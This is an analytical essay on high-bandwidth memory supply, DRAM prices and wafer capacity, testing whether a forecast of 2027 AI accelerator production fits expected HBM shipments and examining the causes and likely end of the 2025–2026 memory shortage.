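Memory per compute die rose from 80 GB on the H100 to 144 GB on the B300 in three years, a factor of 1.8, or 1.22 a year. Dean's discount of 1.2 a year compounds to 1.73 over three years, only 4% less than the rise in memory.

The match is a coincidence either way, but it is a helpful one if Dean meant production in gigabytes rather than wafers. He doesn't specify which. The 2.5-fold expansion he cites was of production lines, which suggests wafers. In that case, lower yields use up the 1.2 discount, and none of it is left to cover the extra gigabytes on each chip. If he meant gigabytes, the total already includes the yield losses, so the discount can cover larger memories.

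Later figures support the second reading. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast that HBM consumption would rise by over 130% in 2025 and over 70% in 2026. TrendForce gives no unit, but it cites rising capacity per chip as one cause, so it is probably measuring gigabytes. Consumption would then grow at least 3.9-fold in two years, close to the fourfold increase that Dean's annual doubling would produce.

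Wafer capacity has grown much more slowly. For 2024, TrendForce put HBM capacity at 130,000 wafers a month for Samsung, 120,000–125,000 for SK Hynix and about 20,000 for Micron, or about 270,000 in total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production*. The industry estimates in TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) imply a total of 400,000 to 500,000 by the end of 2026, which is growth of 21 to 36% a year.

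If both sets of figures are right, HBM output per wafer of capacity more than doubled in two years, although Dean expected manufacturing difficulty to reduce it. Memory makers switched from 16-gigabit to 24-gigabit dies, and their yields probably improved. Samsung also seems to have left some capacity idle in 2024, before its HBM3E passed customers' tests.

The starting year also matters because Dean's growth rates run from 2024, when some of Nvidia's Hopper chips were already H200s. Weighting Epoch AI's quarterly shipment estimates by its estimates of the H200's share gives an average of about 95 GB per Hopper die that year. Reaching 144 GB by 2027 requires growth of 15% a year, which is less than the discount of 1.2 a year allows for.

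TrendForce expects growth in HBM shipments to slow to 50–60% in 2027. That would make HBM output in 2027 about six times its 2024 level. Because memory per die rises 1.5-fold, this would be enough for four times as many dies, compared with 4.5 times in Dean's forecast. His growth rate of 1.65 times a year should have been about 1.59, a small error for a forecast that leaves out memory per chip.

Epoch AI collected estimates of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity that rise from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 90,000–110,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoints imply 1.63-fold growth a year, close to the 1.65-fold growth in Dean's forecast after his discount. Before the discount, he had assumed that capacity would double each year.

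### An older forecast and a newer one

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, from August 2024, skipped this step before Dean did. It is now mostly of historical interest, but many later scenarios drew on the same kind of reasoning. It also named CoWoS and HBM as the joint limits on GPU production. Because it projected similar growth rates for both, it put growth in the number of GPU dies at 30 to 100% a year. Its median estimate was that chipmakers could supply 100 million H100e for a single training run by 2030, with an 80% confidence interval of 20 to 400 million.

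That projection is explicitly about dies of a fixed size. The forecast notes in a footnote that the number of chips may grow more slowly than the number of dies, since Nvidia puts two dies in a B200, but it includes no similar caveat about memory. This omission leaves the memory requirement uncertain by a factor of 2.4, because 100 million H100e would hold 8 EB of HBM at 80 GB each but 3.3 EB at Rubin's 33 GB per H100e.

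The 2024 study also used low forecasts of HBM supply. It cited SK Hynix's projection of 60% growth a year, which probably referred to revenue, and an analyst firm's estimate that production volume would grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. TrendForce's growth figure for 2025 was almost three times the 45% estimate.

A more recent forecast, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (June 2026), does begin with memory per chip. TrendForce attributed most of that year's growth in HBM demand to custom chips, whose memory was rising from 96 or 192 GB to 216 or 288 GB. It expected Rubin to have about as much memory as its predecessor and to add to demand through higher shipments. For 2027, it assumed 384 GB per Rubin Ultra GPU and more custom chips, such as Google's TPUs.

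TrendForce doesn't convert its forecast into H100e, so the forecast can't replace Dean's. It does show how sensitive the conversion is to the number of compute dies per GPU. If the 384 GB belong to a GPU with two compute dies, each die has 192 GB. Memory per die would then have risen 27% a year from the 2024 average, and Dean's discount would no longer cover that growth.

### The 2027 flow in exabytes and wafers

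Dean's figure of 25 million for 2027 is a chip area, measured in H100 dies. If each unit counts as one Rubin die, the industry makes 12.5 million Rubins with 3.6 EB of HBM. But Dean expected a Rubin to have 2.4 times the area of an H100 die, which gives 10.4 million Rubins with 3.0 EB.

The other starting point is Dean's 60 million H100e. He expected a Rubin to be worth six H100s, which means 10 million Rubins and 2.9 EB of memory. This is close to the 3.0 EB because both calculations assume the Rubin he expected. The Rubin that Nvidia actually sells is worth 8.8 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic, so 60 million H100e takes only 6.8 million Rubins and 2.0 EB.

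Dean's 2027 figures for chips and compute therefore no longer agree. If the industry made 12.5 million of the real Rubins, it would add about 110 million H100e, nearly twice his forecast.

The table converts each result into wafers at 950 good gigabytes per wafer, the middle estimate from the earlier wafer calculation. The ranges use that calculation's high and low cases of 1,320 and 630 GB per wafer.

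| Reading of the 2027 forecast | HBM | Wafers per month | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million dies at 80 GB, as on the H100 | 2.0 EB | 175,000 | 125,000–265,000 |
| 60 million H100e at 33 GB, as on the actual Rubin | 2.0 EB | 175,000 | 125,000–265,000 |
| 60 million H100e at 48 GB, as on the Rubin Dean expected | 2.9 EB | 250,000 | 180,000–380,000 |
| 25 million dies at 144 GB, as on the B300 and Rubin | 3.6 EB | 315,000 | 225,000–475,000 |
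| 25 million packages at 288 GB (a misreading) | 7.2 EB | 630,000 | 455,000–950,000 |

The first two rows agree by coincidence. Assuming that every 2027 die has as much memory as an H100 gets the memory per die wrong by a factor of 1.8, but it still gives the right amount of HBM for 60 million H100e because Rubin turned out so much faster than Dean expected.

Each year's production includes more than one type of chip. Suppose Rubins supply 60% of the 60 million H100e, B300s 10%, and chips with the memory of Google's TPU v7 the remaining 30%. By the export-rule measure Dean uses, a B300 has 76 GB per H100e and the TPU has about 83 GB. The average is then 52 GB per H100e, for a total of 3.1 EB. These shares are made up, but a mix like this seems more likely than a year of only Rubins, and the total is close to the one for Dean's own chip.

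Custom chips could push the total higher. In 2024, Google's TPU v5p had about 205 GB of memory per H100e, because each chip had 95 GB and counts as 0.46 H100e in Epoch AI's shipment data. The TPU v7 has less than half as much memory per H100e. Counterpoint Research expects HBM per custom chip to grow by 2028, but that will raise memory per H100e only if the chips' speed grows more slowly than their memory.

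Dean's imagined inference chip is the extreme case, at 178 GB per H100e. In his forecast, the leading company runs AI researchers on the equivalent of 10,000 of these chips by the end of 2027, which takes only 0.18 EB. But he also expects "a wave of production" of specialized inference chips that year. Each tenth of the 60 million H100e supplied by chips like his would require 1.1 EB of HBM, more than half of what the full 60 million would require if Rubins supplied all of it.

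### How much HBM the industry ships

Memory makers don't publish their HBM output in gigabytes, so the yearly totals have to come from analysts' forecasts. In May 2025, TrendForce (2025) expected shipments to pass 30 billion gigabits (3.75 EB) in 2026. Working back from that figure with the growth rates for 2025 and 2026 gives the totals for 2024 and 2025. In August 2026, TrendForce forecast that shipments would grow by 50–60% in 2027 but still fall short of demand.

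A second method uses HBM's share of all DRAM bits, which TrendForce's June forecast put at about 8% in 2025, 9% in 2026 and 13% in 2027. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a newspaper estimate of 40 EB for total DRAM in 2026, with growth limited to 10–15% a year. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* forecasts faster DRAM supply growth in 2027, at 24%.

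| HBM shipments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the 30 billion gigabits and growth rates | 1.0 EB | 2.2 EB | 3.75 EB | 5.6–6.0 EB |
| From HBM's share of DRAM bits | – | 2.8–2.9 EB | 3.6 EB | 6.4 EB |

The two methods give similar figures for 2026. For 2027, the second method implies growth of 79%, well above the 50–60% that TrendForce forecast two months later. Rounding accounts for some of the gap, since the shares are whole percentages and the unrounded ones could imply growth as low as 63%. TrendForce may also have become more pessimistic about supply over the summer. Applying its lowest growth rate to the lower 2026 figure gives 5.4 EB, so a fair range for 2027 is 5.4 to 6.4 EB.

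Revenue provides a rough check on the table's two estimates for 2025. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) gives TrendForce's average price as $1.67 per gigabit in 2026, or about $13.40 per gigabyte, rising to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027. Epoch AI uses a market size of $35 billion for 2025, which at the 2026 price would be 2.6 EB, between the two estimates.

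The same check suggests that the 2026 figures may be too low. Bernstein's estimates of third-quarter HBM revenue for Samsung and SK Hynix total $16.3 billion, which equals 1.2 EB at TrendForce's average price. The true volume was probably smaller because HBM4 costs more than the average, but a pace of 3.75 EB a year works out to less than 1 EB a quarter for all three makers together.

Forecasts of this market have missed badly before. Webb (2025) predicted in *HBM Memory Future Technology, Cost, and Market Size* that revenue growth would slow to 20% a year in 2026 and 2027 while customers worked through what they had already bought. Based on TrendForce's later figures for volume and price, revenue grows by about 40% in 2026, to $50 billion, and then more than triples in 2027. Most of the 2027 increase comes from higher prices, not from more memory.

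### Comparison with reported wafer capacity

TrendForce cites industry estimates of 150,000–200,000 HBM wafers a month each for Samsung and SK Hynix. Micron had 40,000–50,000 in 2025 and should reach around 100,000 by the end of 2026. Another report in the same article suggests that Samsung may be at the bottom of its range, processing about 150,000 wafers a month for HBM, half of them for HBM4.

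A total of 400,000 to 500,000 wafers a month is enough even for the 3.6 EB reading, which needs 315,000 in the middle case and 475,000 in the worst. The mistaken 7.2 EB figure needs 630,000 in the middle case, so the total would be enough only with the best yields.

The figure of 950 GB per wafer may be too high. If Micron's capacity averaged 70,000 wafers a month over 2026, the three makers together averaged 370,000 to 470,000. Dividing the year's 3.6–3.75 EB by that capacity gives about 640 to 840 GB per wafer. At the midpoint of 740 GB, the 3.6 EB reading requires about 405,000 wafers a month, just within the capacity expected at the end of 2026.

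Several factors could explain why this figure is lower than the calculated 950. Factories don't always run full, some capacity may go to base dies, and wafers started late in the year don't become finished memory until the next. The 2026 shipment figure may also be too low, as the revenue check suggests. Yields are improving as well. TrendForce relays a press report that Samsung's HBM4 yield had risen to nearly 80%, from about 60% six months earlier. If that yield covers the whole process from wafer to finished stack, a wafer of 24-gigabit dies would supply about 1,160 GB.

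Capacity will also be larger in 2027. TrendForce forecast in June that HBM's share of DRAM wafers would rise from 22% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later. Even if memory makers added no DRAM wafers, that shift would raise HBM capacity by 36%, to between 545,000 and 680,000 wafers a month.

These shares also let us check the trade ratio against a source other than Micron. If HBM takes 22% of wafers and supplies 9% of bits, a gigabyte of HBM uses 2.9 times the wafer area of an average gigabyte of other DRAM. The ratio is 2.5 with the figures for 2025 and 2.9 with those for 2027. The ratio to DDR5 should be somewhat higher, because the other DRAM includes older, less dense types. Sean reports that TrendForce itself now puts the DDR5 ratio at three to four.

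These figures exclude the LPDDR5X for host processors. In Nvidia's revised Rubin racks, it requires more than 40% as many wafers as the HBM does, but it does not use what the industry reports as HBM capacity.

### Whether the forecast fits

Comparing chips with memory shipments requires two corrections. The eight-week lag between packaging and sale raises the year's HBM demand by about 7% if chip area grows as fast as Dean expected for 2027. If 5% of packages also fail in final assembly, the 2.0 to 3.6 EB of HBM in finished chips requires shipments of 2.3 to 4.1 EB.

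The forecast fits within the 5.4 to 6.4 EB of memory expected in 2027. Even the most demanding valid reading leaves about 24% of the lowest supply estimate unused. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026) reports that TrendForce still expects the current shortage to last through 2027. But memory is short relative to what chip designers want to buy, which is apparently more than Dean forecast.

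Total memory depends most on the memory assumed per unit of compute. For 60 million H100e, the total is 2.0 EB at Rubin's 33 GB per H100e and 4.6 EB at the B300's 76 GB. Mistaking a die for a package also doubles the total. Gigabytes per wafer has the next largest effect, differing by a factor of 2.1 between the high and low cases, but it changes only the number of wafers. The uncertainty in 2027 shipments is less than 20%.

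The same method, applied to 2025, gives only around half the memory that the industry actually shipped. Dean forecast 9 million H100-sized dies for that year. At 96 GB per die, as on the B200, or 144 GB, as on the B300, they would hold 0.9 to 1.3 EB. The industry shipped 2.2 to 2.9 EB.

Part of the gap is extra silicon, which is no problem for the forecast because it means the industry was ahead of it. Nvidia alone had shipped 6 million Blackwell dies by late 2025, and the 9 million was supposed to cover every company's chips. Other causes do matter, because they mean a given amount of compute uses more HBM than the conversion suggests. Many AMD and Google chips had more memory per H100e than Nvidia's Blackwells. HBM demand was also growing so fast that the eight-week lag added about 14%. Companies built up stocks too. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI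 assumes that the part for AI chips was mostly HBM. At the 2026 average price, that is roughly 0.2 EB.

It's hard to tell how much each cause contributed, so the conversion is probably better as a lower bound than as a central estimate.

Comparing growth rates avoids some of this, because any constant error cancels out. Dean's headline figure of 2.25-fold a year is growth in total computing power. Additions to that total rise from 5 to 60 million H100e between 2024 and 2027 in his table, or 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slightly faster than Dean expected.

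The levels are close as well. Epoch AI's shipment estimates add up to 3.4 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2024, which is consistent with Dean's 5 million for the full year. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI put the total stock at more than 15 million in January 2026, compared with Dean's 18 million for the end of 2025. Most of that difference probably dates from before 2024, since Dean started with a stock of 4 million at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's data reach 1.6 million by then. Those data begin in 2022 and cover only Nvidia and Google for 2022 and 2023.

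If Dean's 11 million H100e for 2025 grew 2.5-fold a year, the 2027 flow would be 69 million. That rate doesn't include Rubin, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Epoch AI sees weak signs that growth has been slowing, though the slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations.

HBM supply won't grow nearly that fast in 2027. For the flow to rise from Dean's 25 million H100e in 2026 to 60 million with only 50–60% more memory, each gigabyte has to support 1.5 to 1.6 times as much computing power as the year before. Replacing B300s with Rubins raises computing power per gigabyte 2.3-fold, so the increase is achievable even if many of the chips sold in 2027 are not Rubins.

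Dean's die count fits much more closely. It rises 56%, from 16 to 25 million, which is in the middle of TrendForce's range for HBM growth. The industry can therefore make that many dies if the average memory per die stays at its 2026 level. If every die carried a third more memory, as Rubin Ultra's would at 384 GB per GPU, the same HBM supply would allow only 13 to 20% more dies than in 2026.

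## What the 2025–2026 shortage shows about memory as a limit on accelerators

The accelerators in AI 2027 need less HBM than the industry expects to ship in 2027, yet nearly every kind of memory has been short since late 2025. High prices make it clear that DRAM is scarce, and HBM makers seem to have sold all they could make since mid-2025. The evidence that a lack of HBM held down the number of accelerators is weaker, because packaging and advanced logic have also limited output at times.

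### Prices, and when the shortage might end

The contract price of a 16-gigabit (2 GB) DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or from about $4 to $24 per gigabyte. Herbst reports these figures in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026), from an earnings call by Team Group, a Taiwanese company that sells memory modules.

Total DRAM industry revenue rose almost as fast. The first row below is from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), and the trade publication Evertiq reported TrendForce's later figures.

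| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +25% |

The first-quarter 2026 figure follows from the growth rate in Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TrendForce had forecast that average DRAM prices would rise 80–85% that quarter, enough to account for the entire increase in revenue. Over the full year, revenue grew 4.7-fold. DRAM output in gigabytes grows only 10–15% a year, so the average price per gigabyte must have risen about fourfold.

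Prices are now rising more slowly. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the fourth quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Long-term agreements cap prices for nearly half of the volume, and PC and phone makers can't absorb much higher prices.

Slower price rises don't necessarily mean memory is easier to get. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to grow. Both could be right if Han's sources are smaller buyers, whose allocations can shrink while the total grows. The chief executive of Team Group, one such buyer, said the company has contracts but doesn't receive enough memory under them, so it pays 30–50% more on the spot market.

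SK Hynix has the longest forecast, saying the shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). SK Hynix benefits if customers believe this, because they will accept worse terms in long-term agreements, which already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung also expects shortages for years. Team Group, which also sells memory, doesn't expect supply to meet demand before the second half of 2028.

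Forecasters that don't sell memory mostly expect the shortage to end earlier. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects the imbalance to last beyond 2027 in key segments. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) gives 2028 as the likely turning point because new factories start up then. In *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, the Washington think tank CSIS doesn't expect SK Hynix's new plants to bring relief before late 2027. Some time in 2028 seems the best guess for the end of the shortage, though the timing depends on AI spending as much as on factories.

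### What Epoch AI measured

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's HBM went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It calculated their demand in dollars from chip numbers and divided by the size of the HBM market. Memory makers don't consistently report HBM sales separately, so Epoch AI worked out each quarter's market from one company at a time:

HBM market = one company's HBM revenue ÷ that company's share of the HBM market

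SK Hynix said that HBM made up 40% of its DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2024, and Counterpoint Research estimates each maker's market share. Epoch AI checked its quarterly estimates against Micron's totals for the whole HBM market, which were $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

| Share taken by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
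| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 86% | 84% |

Over all of 2025, they took about 90% of HBM and 87% of CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic (12% in the first version of Epoch AI's estimate). Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, close to TrendForce's independent estimate of 68%.

The HBM shares depend on prices as well as quantities, because Epoch AI multiplies the gigabytes in each chip by an assumed price. If that price is 5% too high, the true share for the last quarter of 2025 is 92% instead of 97%. Epoch AI also counts the unfinished chips Nvidia held in late January 2026 as 2025 production, which probably makes that quarter's share too high.

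Newer memory costs more per gigabyte, so a buyer's share of HBM spending also differs from its share of gigabytes. Epoch AI cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024. If these were older 16 GB stacks at $12–15 per gigabyte, they made up about 11% of that year's HBM in gigabytes but only 7–9% in dollars. The four American designers bought mostly newer memory, so their share of gigabytes was probably somewhat lower than their share of spending.

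Dollar figures also misstate growth in HBM shipments. From 2024 to 2025, the HBM market grew 1.9-fold in dollars, while shipments grew at least 2.3-fold in gigabytes according to TrendForce's figures, so the average price per gigabyte fell. In 2027, dollar figures will instead overstate growth in shipments, since most of the expected revenue growth comes from higher prices.

HBM's share of what these companies spend on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, and logic's stayed at 13–14%. HBM spending rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. The average price per gigabyte fell, so the increase came from more chips with more memory on each and isn't evidence of scarcity.

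A 97% share doesn't prove scarcity either, because HBM has hardly any use outside AI chips and these four companies would probably buy most of it even in a glut. The behavior of buyers and sellers is better evidence. All three HBM makers were effectively sold out by May 2026, according to Epoch AI, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Nvidia also had little HBM in reserve. Epoch AI's assumptions about Nvidia's raw materials imply that it held $0.9–2 billion of HBM in January 2026, or one to three weeks of purchases.

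HBM was scarce for only part of 2025. Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 supply in May 2025, and the early HBM3E prices in those talks were well below 2025 prices, as TrendForce reports in *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025). Buyers had more bargaining power than suppliers until the third quarter. This fits Epoch AI's timing, in which the four designers took nearly all HBM only in the second half of the year.

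### Whether HBM held back accelerators

The number of accelerators the industry can make is the smallest of three numbers:

accelerators = min(compute dies ÷ dies per package, packages CoWoS can assemble, HBM ÷ GB per package)

HBM can be sold out even when something else limits accelerator production more tightly, as packaging did in late 2024 and early 2025. These four customers alone filled 98–99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so there would have been few packages for additional HBM. The HBM market also shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion between the two quarters.

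TSMC then expanded CoWoS, and the four designers' share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025. From the third quarter, HBM was probably the smallest of the three. This is uncertain mainly because the remaining packaging capacity may not all have been idle. Epoch AI thinks chip designers it doesn't track used part of it.

Some HBM also went into accelerators that nobody could use yet because of export rules. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers. They held 0.1 EB of HBM, enough for 350,000 B300s.

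By 2026 advanced logic had become scarce too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* describes wafers made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process, N3, as one of the biggest constraints on AI computing power. AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and should take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, which summarizes the SemiAnalysis work. Epoch AI's 10% is compatible with these shares because it covers all 3 to 5 nanometer wafers in 2025, when Nvidia's chips still used the older of these processes. Rubin uses N3.

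SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now used for smartphones could make another 700,000 Rubins. Those would need 0.2 EB of HBM, about 5% of what the industry ships in 2026. Accelerator designers can get the wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they would still need the extra memory. Both N3 wafers and HBM are in short supply in 2026, so if designers got more of one, the supply of the other would soon limit production.

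Memory prices might also limit accelerators by taking up more of their buyers' budgets. The largest cloud companies will spend 47% of their capital budgets on DRAM and flash memory in 2026 and 68% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026). TrendForce expects the budgets themselves to grow by 50% in 2027. These figures imply that memory spending more than doubles while spending on everything else, including compute dies, buildings and power, falls by 9%. The 68% is probably too high, because such a fall is hard to believe during a building boom and TrendForce made the forecast in August, before price rises slowed.

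### When DDR5 became worth more than HBM

A wafer of HBM brings in more money than a wafer of DDR5 only if the price per gigabyte is higher by more than the trade ratio:

revenue per HBM wafer ÷ revenue per DDR5 wafer = (HBM price ÷ DDR5 price) ÷ trade ratio

TrendForce estimated that HBM3E cost four to five times as much as server DDR5 before the shortage. In December 2025 it expected that ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026. DDR5 has risen more than that forecast implied, reaching $24 per gigabyte in September, compared with an average HBM price of about $13.40 per gigabyte for 2026.

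| | HBM price ÷ DDR5 price | HBM revenue per wafer (DDR5 = 1), at a trade ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 4–5 | 1.3–1.7 |
| TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2026 | 1–2 | 0.3–0.7 |
| 2026 average HBM, September DDR5 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The last row exaggerates the gap, because cloud companies with price ceilings pay less than $24 and the newest HBM costs more than the average, but the order is clear. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted in October that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E. In June 2026, TrendForce used die sizes, yields and the price of 64 GB server modules to date the change to the first quarter of that year.

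HBM prices lagged because makers and buyers agree on them once a year. In January, analysts expected Micron to raise its HBM prices by 22% in 2026, Samsung by 8% and SK Hynix by only 1%, according to S&P Global (2026). They expected SK Hynix's ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 78%, which turned out to be far too low.

HBM has become a much smaller part of SK Hynix's business. It made up 40% of DRAM revenue at the end of 2024. For the third quarter of 2026, Bernstein estimates HBM revenue at $7.6 billion, which is 14% of the company's $55 billion.

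Memory makers could therefore either switch wafers to DDR5 or demand higher prices for HBM, and they did some of both. TrendForce reported in December 2025 that some were moving capacity to DDR5, and by mid-2026 it expected HBM contract prices for 2027 to multiply. That increase may already have begun. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 15–20% including HBM, compared with 10–15% for ordinary DRAM alone. In the first quarter, including HBM had lowered the average.

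HBM was therefore "sold out" only at last year's prices. Accelerator designers have few rival buyers of HBM to outbid, but they can outbid DDR5 buyers for the wafers. The shift takes perhaps a year, while contracts expire and memory makers convert their lines. TrendForce expects HBM's share of DRAM wafers to rise during 2027, which would be the result of this bidding.

### How much of the shortage comes from HBM

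TrendForce's wafer shares give a rough estimate of how much HBM has taken from other DRAM. The 2024 figure combines two older TrendForce forecasts and is less certain than the rest.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | Left for other DRAM | Change in what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 14% | 86% | |
| 2025 | 18% | 82% | −5% |
| 2026 | 22% | 78% | −5% |
| 2027 | 30% | 70% | −10% |

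If the industry had stopped making HBM in late 2026, it would have had 28% more wafers for ordinary memory, probably enough to end the shortage. But HBM was already using most of those wafers in 2024, when there was no general shortage. The growth in HBM's share took only about 5% of other DRAM's wafers a year, and the total number of wafers was also growing.

A 5% loss of supply could perhaps have raised prices fivefold, since a cloud company that needs memory to finish a server will pay almost anything for it. If so, a small rise in demand would have had the same effect, and the actual rise was not small. TrendForce traces the shortage to the third quarter of 2025, when companies installed more AI servers than expected and the large cloud companies began building up DDR5 stocks. By the end of the year, the cloud companies were also buying memory for general-purpose servers, according to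 Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Extra orders for server modules were again the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

Much of the demand for ordinary memory also comes from AI, because agents and AI servers need it. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centers will take about 70% of memory output in 2026, while HBM is only about 9% of DRAM bits.

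Supply had also grown slowly. TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?* reports that memory makers and their customers held 31 weeks of inventory in early 2023, and calls the shortage partly a classic reversal of that glut. A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, so plants had to be ordered in 2023 to be ready in 2025. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, the analyst Ben Bajarin described chipmakers as still "very concerned about overcapacity". IDC goes further and lists deliberate supply discipline among the causes. Consistent with this, SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone.

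Stockpiling is harder to measure. If every buyer raised its stock by four weeks of use, demand would rise by about 8% for one year, more than HBM's growth took from the supply of other memory. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers.

News of very large orders may have led other buyers to order early for fear of being left out. In October 2025, a South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI wanted 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*. That equals 69% of the capacity that Samsung and SK Hynix had in February 2026 if the figure is monthly, or 6% if it is yearly. In either case, wafers for 2029 used up no memory in 2025.

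Server demand therefore seems to be the largest cause of the price rise in 2025 and 2026, with HBM's growth a smaller one. HBM will matter more in 2027, when it takes twice as many additional wafers. TrendForce gives HBM more weight, and wrote in July 2026 that it was "severely crowding out" server DRAM. That fairly describes HBM's total wafer use, but the yearly changes in that use are too small to explain most of the price rise.

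### Huawei after the export controls

American controls on HBM exports to China, which took effect at the end of December 2024, are a second test of whether HBM limits accelerator production. If it does, a designer without access to foreign HBM can make only as many accelerators as its stockpile and domestic suppliers allow, however many compute dies it has.

Chinese companies bought as though they expected this. Buyers other than the four American designers bought 36% of the world's HBM by value (about $2.65 billion) in the last quarter of 2024 and 15% ($940 million) in the next quarter.

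Huawei's Ascend 910B has four 16 GB stacks of HBM. Samsung's 7 million stacks from December would be enough for 1.75 million of these chips, if Huawei had received all of them and wasted none, or for 875,000 chips with eight stacks each. Huawei could make more only with HBM it had bought earlier, Chinese-made HBM or smuggled stacks.

The purchases are good evidence that Chinese buyers expected HBM to run short, but weaker evidence that a lack of HBM limited Huawei's output. The United States also restricts Huawei's access to the most advanced logic factories, and either restriction alone could keep production low. The clearest sign of an HBM limit would be a stock of finished Huawei compute dies with no memory to go with them.

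The controls also helped Huawei's competitors. The four American designers' HBM purchases rose from about $4.9 billion to $5.6 billion between those two quarters, even though the overall market shrank. Because packaging capacity was already full, the extra memory probably didn't help them much until later in 2025.

### The case for a glut

The memory industry has gone through booms and slumps for decades. High prices lead every maker to build factories at once. The factories open at about the same time, two or three years later, and prices collapse because a finished factory is worth running even at a low price. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, who has followed these cycles since the 1980s, told Fortune (2026) that the AI boom looks like all the others, only bigger. He expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028.

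Others also see a risk of oversupply. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors were already worried about it in July. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) says the risk will come when the new factories start operating. *Micron's massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* (Bryant, 2026) and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) give similar warnings. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half of their mid-year value.

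The makers will have the money to overbuild. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* projects that the three largest will generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from 2026 to 2028, enough to pay for 65 to 87 new factories at CSIS's figure of $15–20 billion each.

TechInsights nevertheless thinks this cycle could be milder, because large buyers now sign long-term agreements. But when prices rose in late 2025, memory makers renegotiated HBM contracts that had come to look too cheap, according to TrendForce. Buyers could do the same in 2028 if they have more bargaining power. SK Hynix's restrained investment is a better reason to doubt an early glut, although rivals may be less restrained.

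The cause of a memory glut matters for compute scenarios. If new factories supply more memory than steady demand can absorb, prices fall and designers can build more accelerators or put more memory on each. Prices also fall if AI companies cut their spending, but in that case they are buying fewer accelerators. In October, the Bank of Korea estimated that such a cut could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion.

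### Forecasts written before the shortage

A shortage means that buyers want more than they can get at the current price, while a scenario's chip count is a forecast of how many chips the industry will make. If the forecast is 10 million accelerators, but the industry makes 11 million and customers want 15 million, memory may be scarce even though the forecast was too low.

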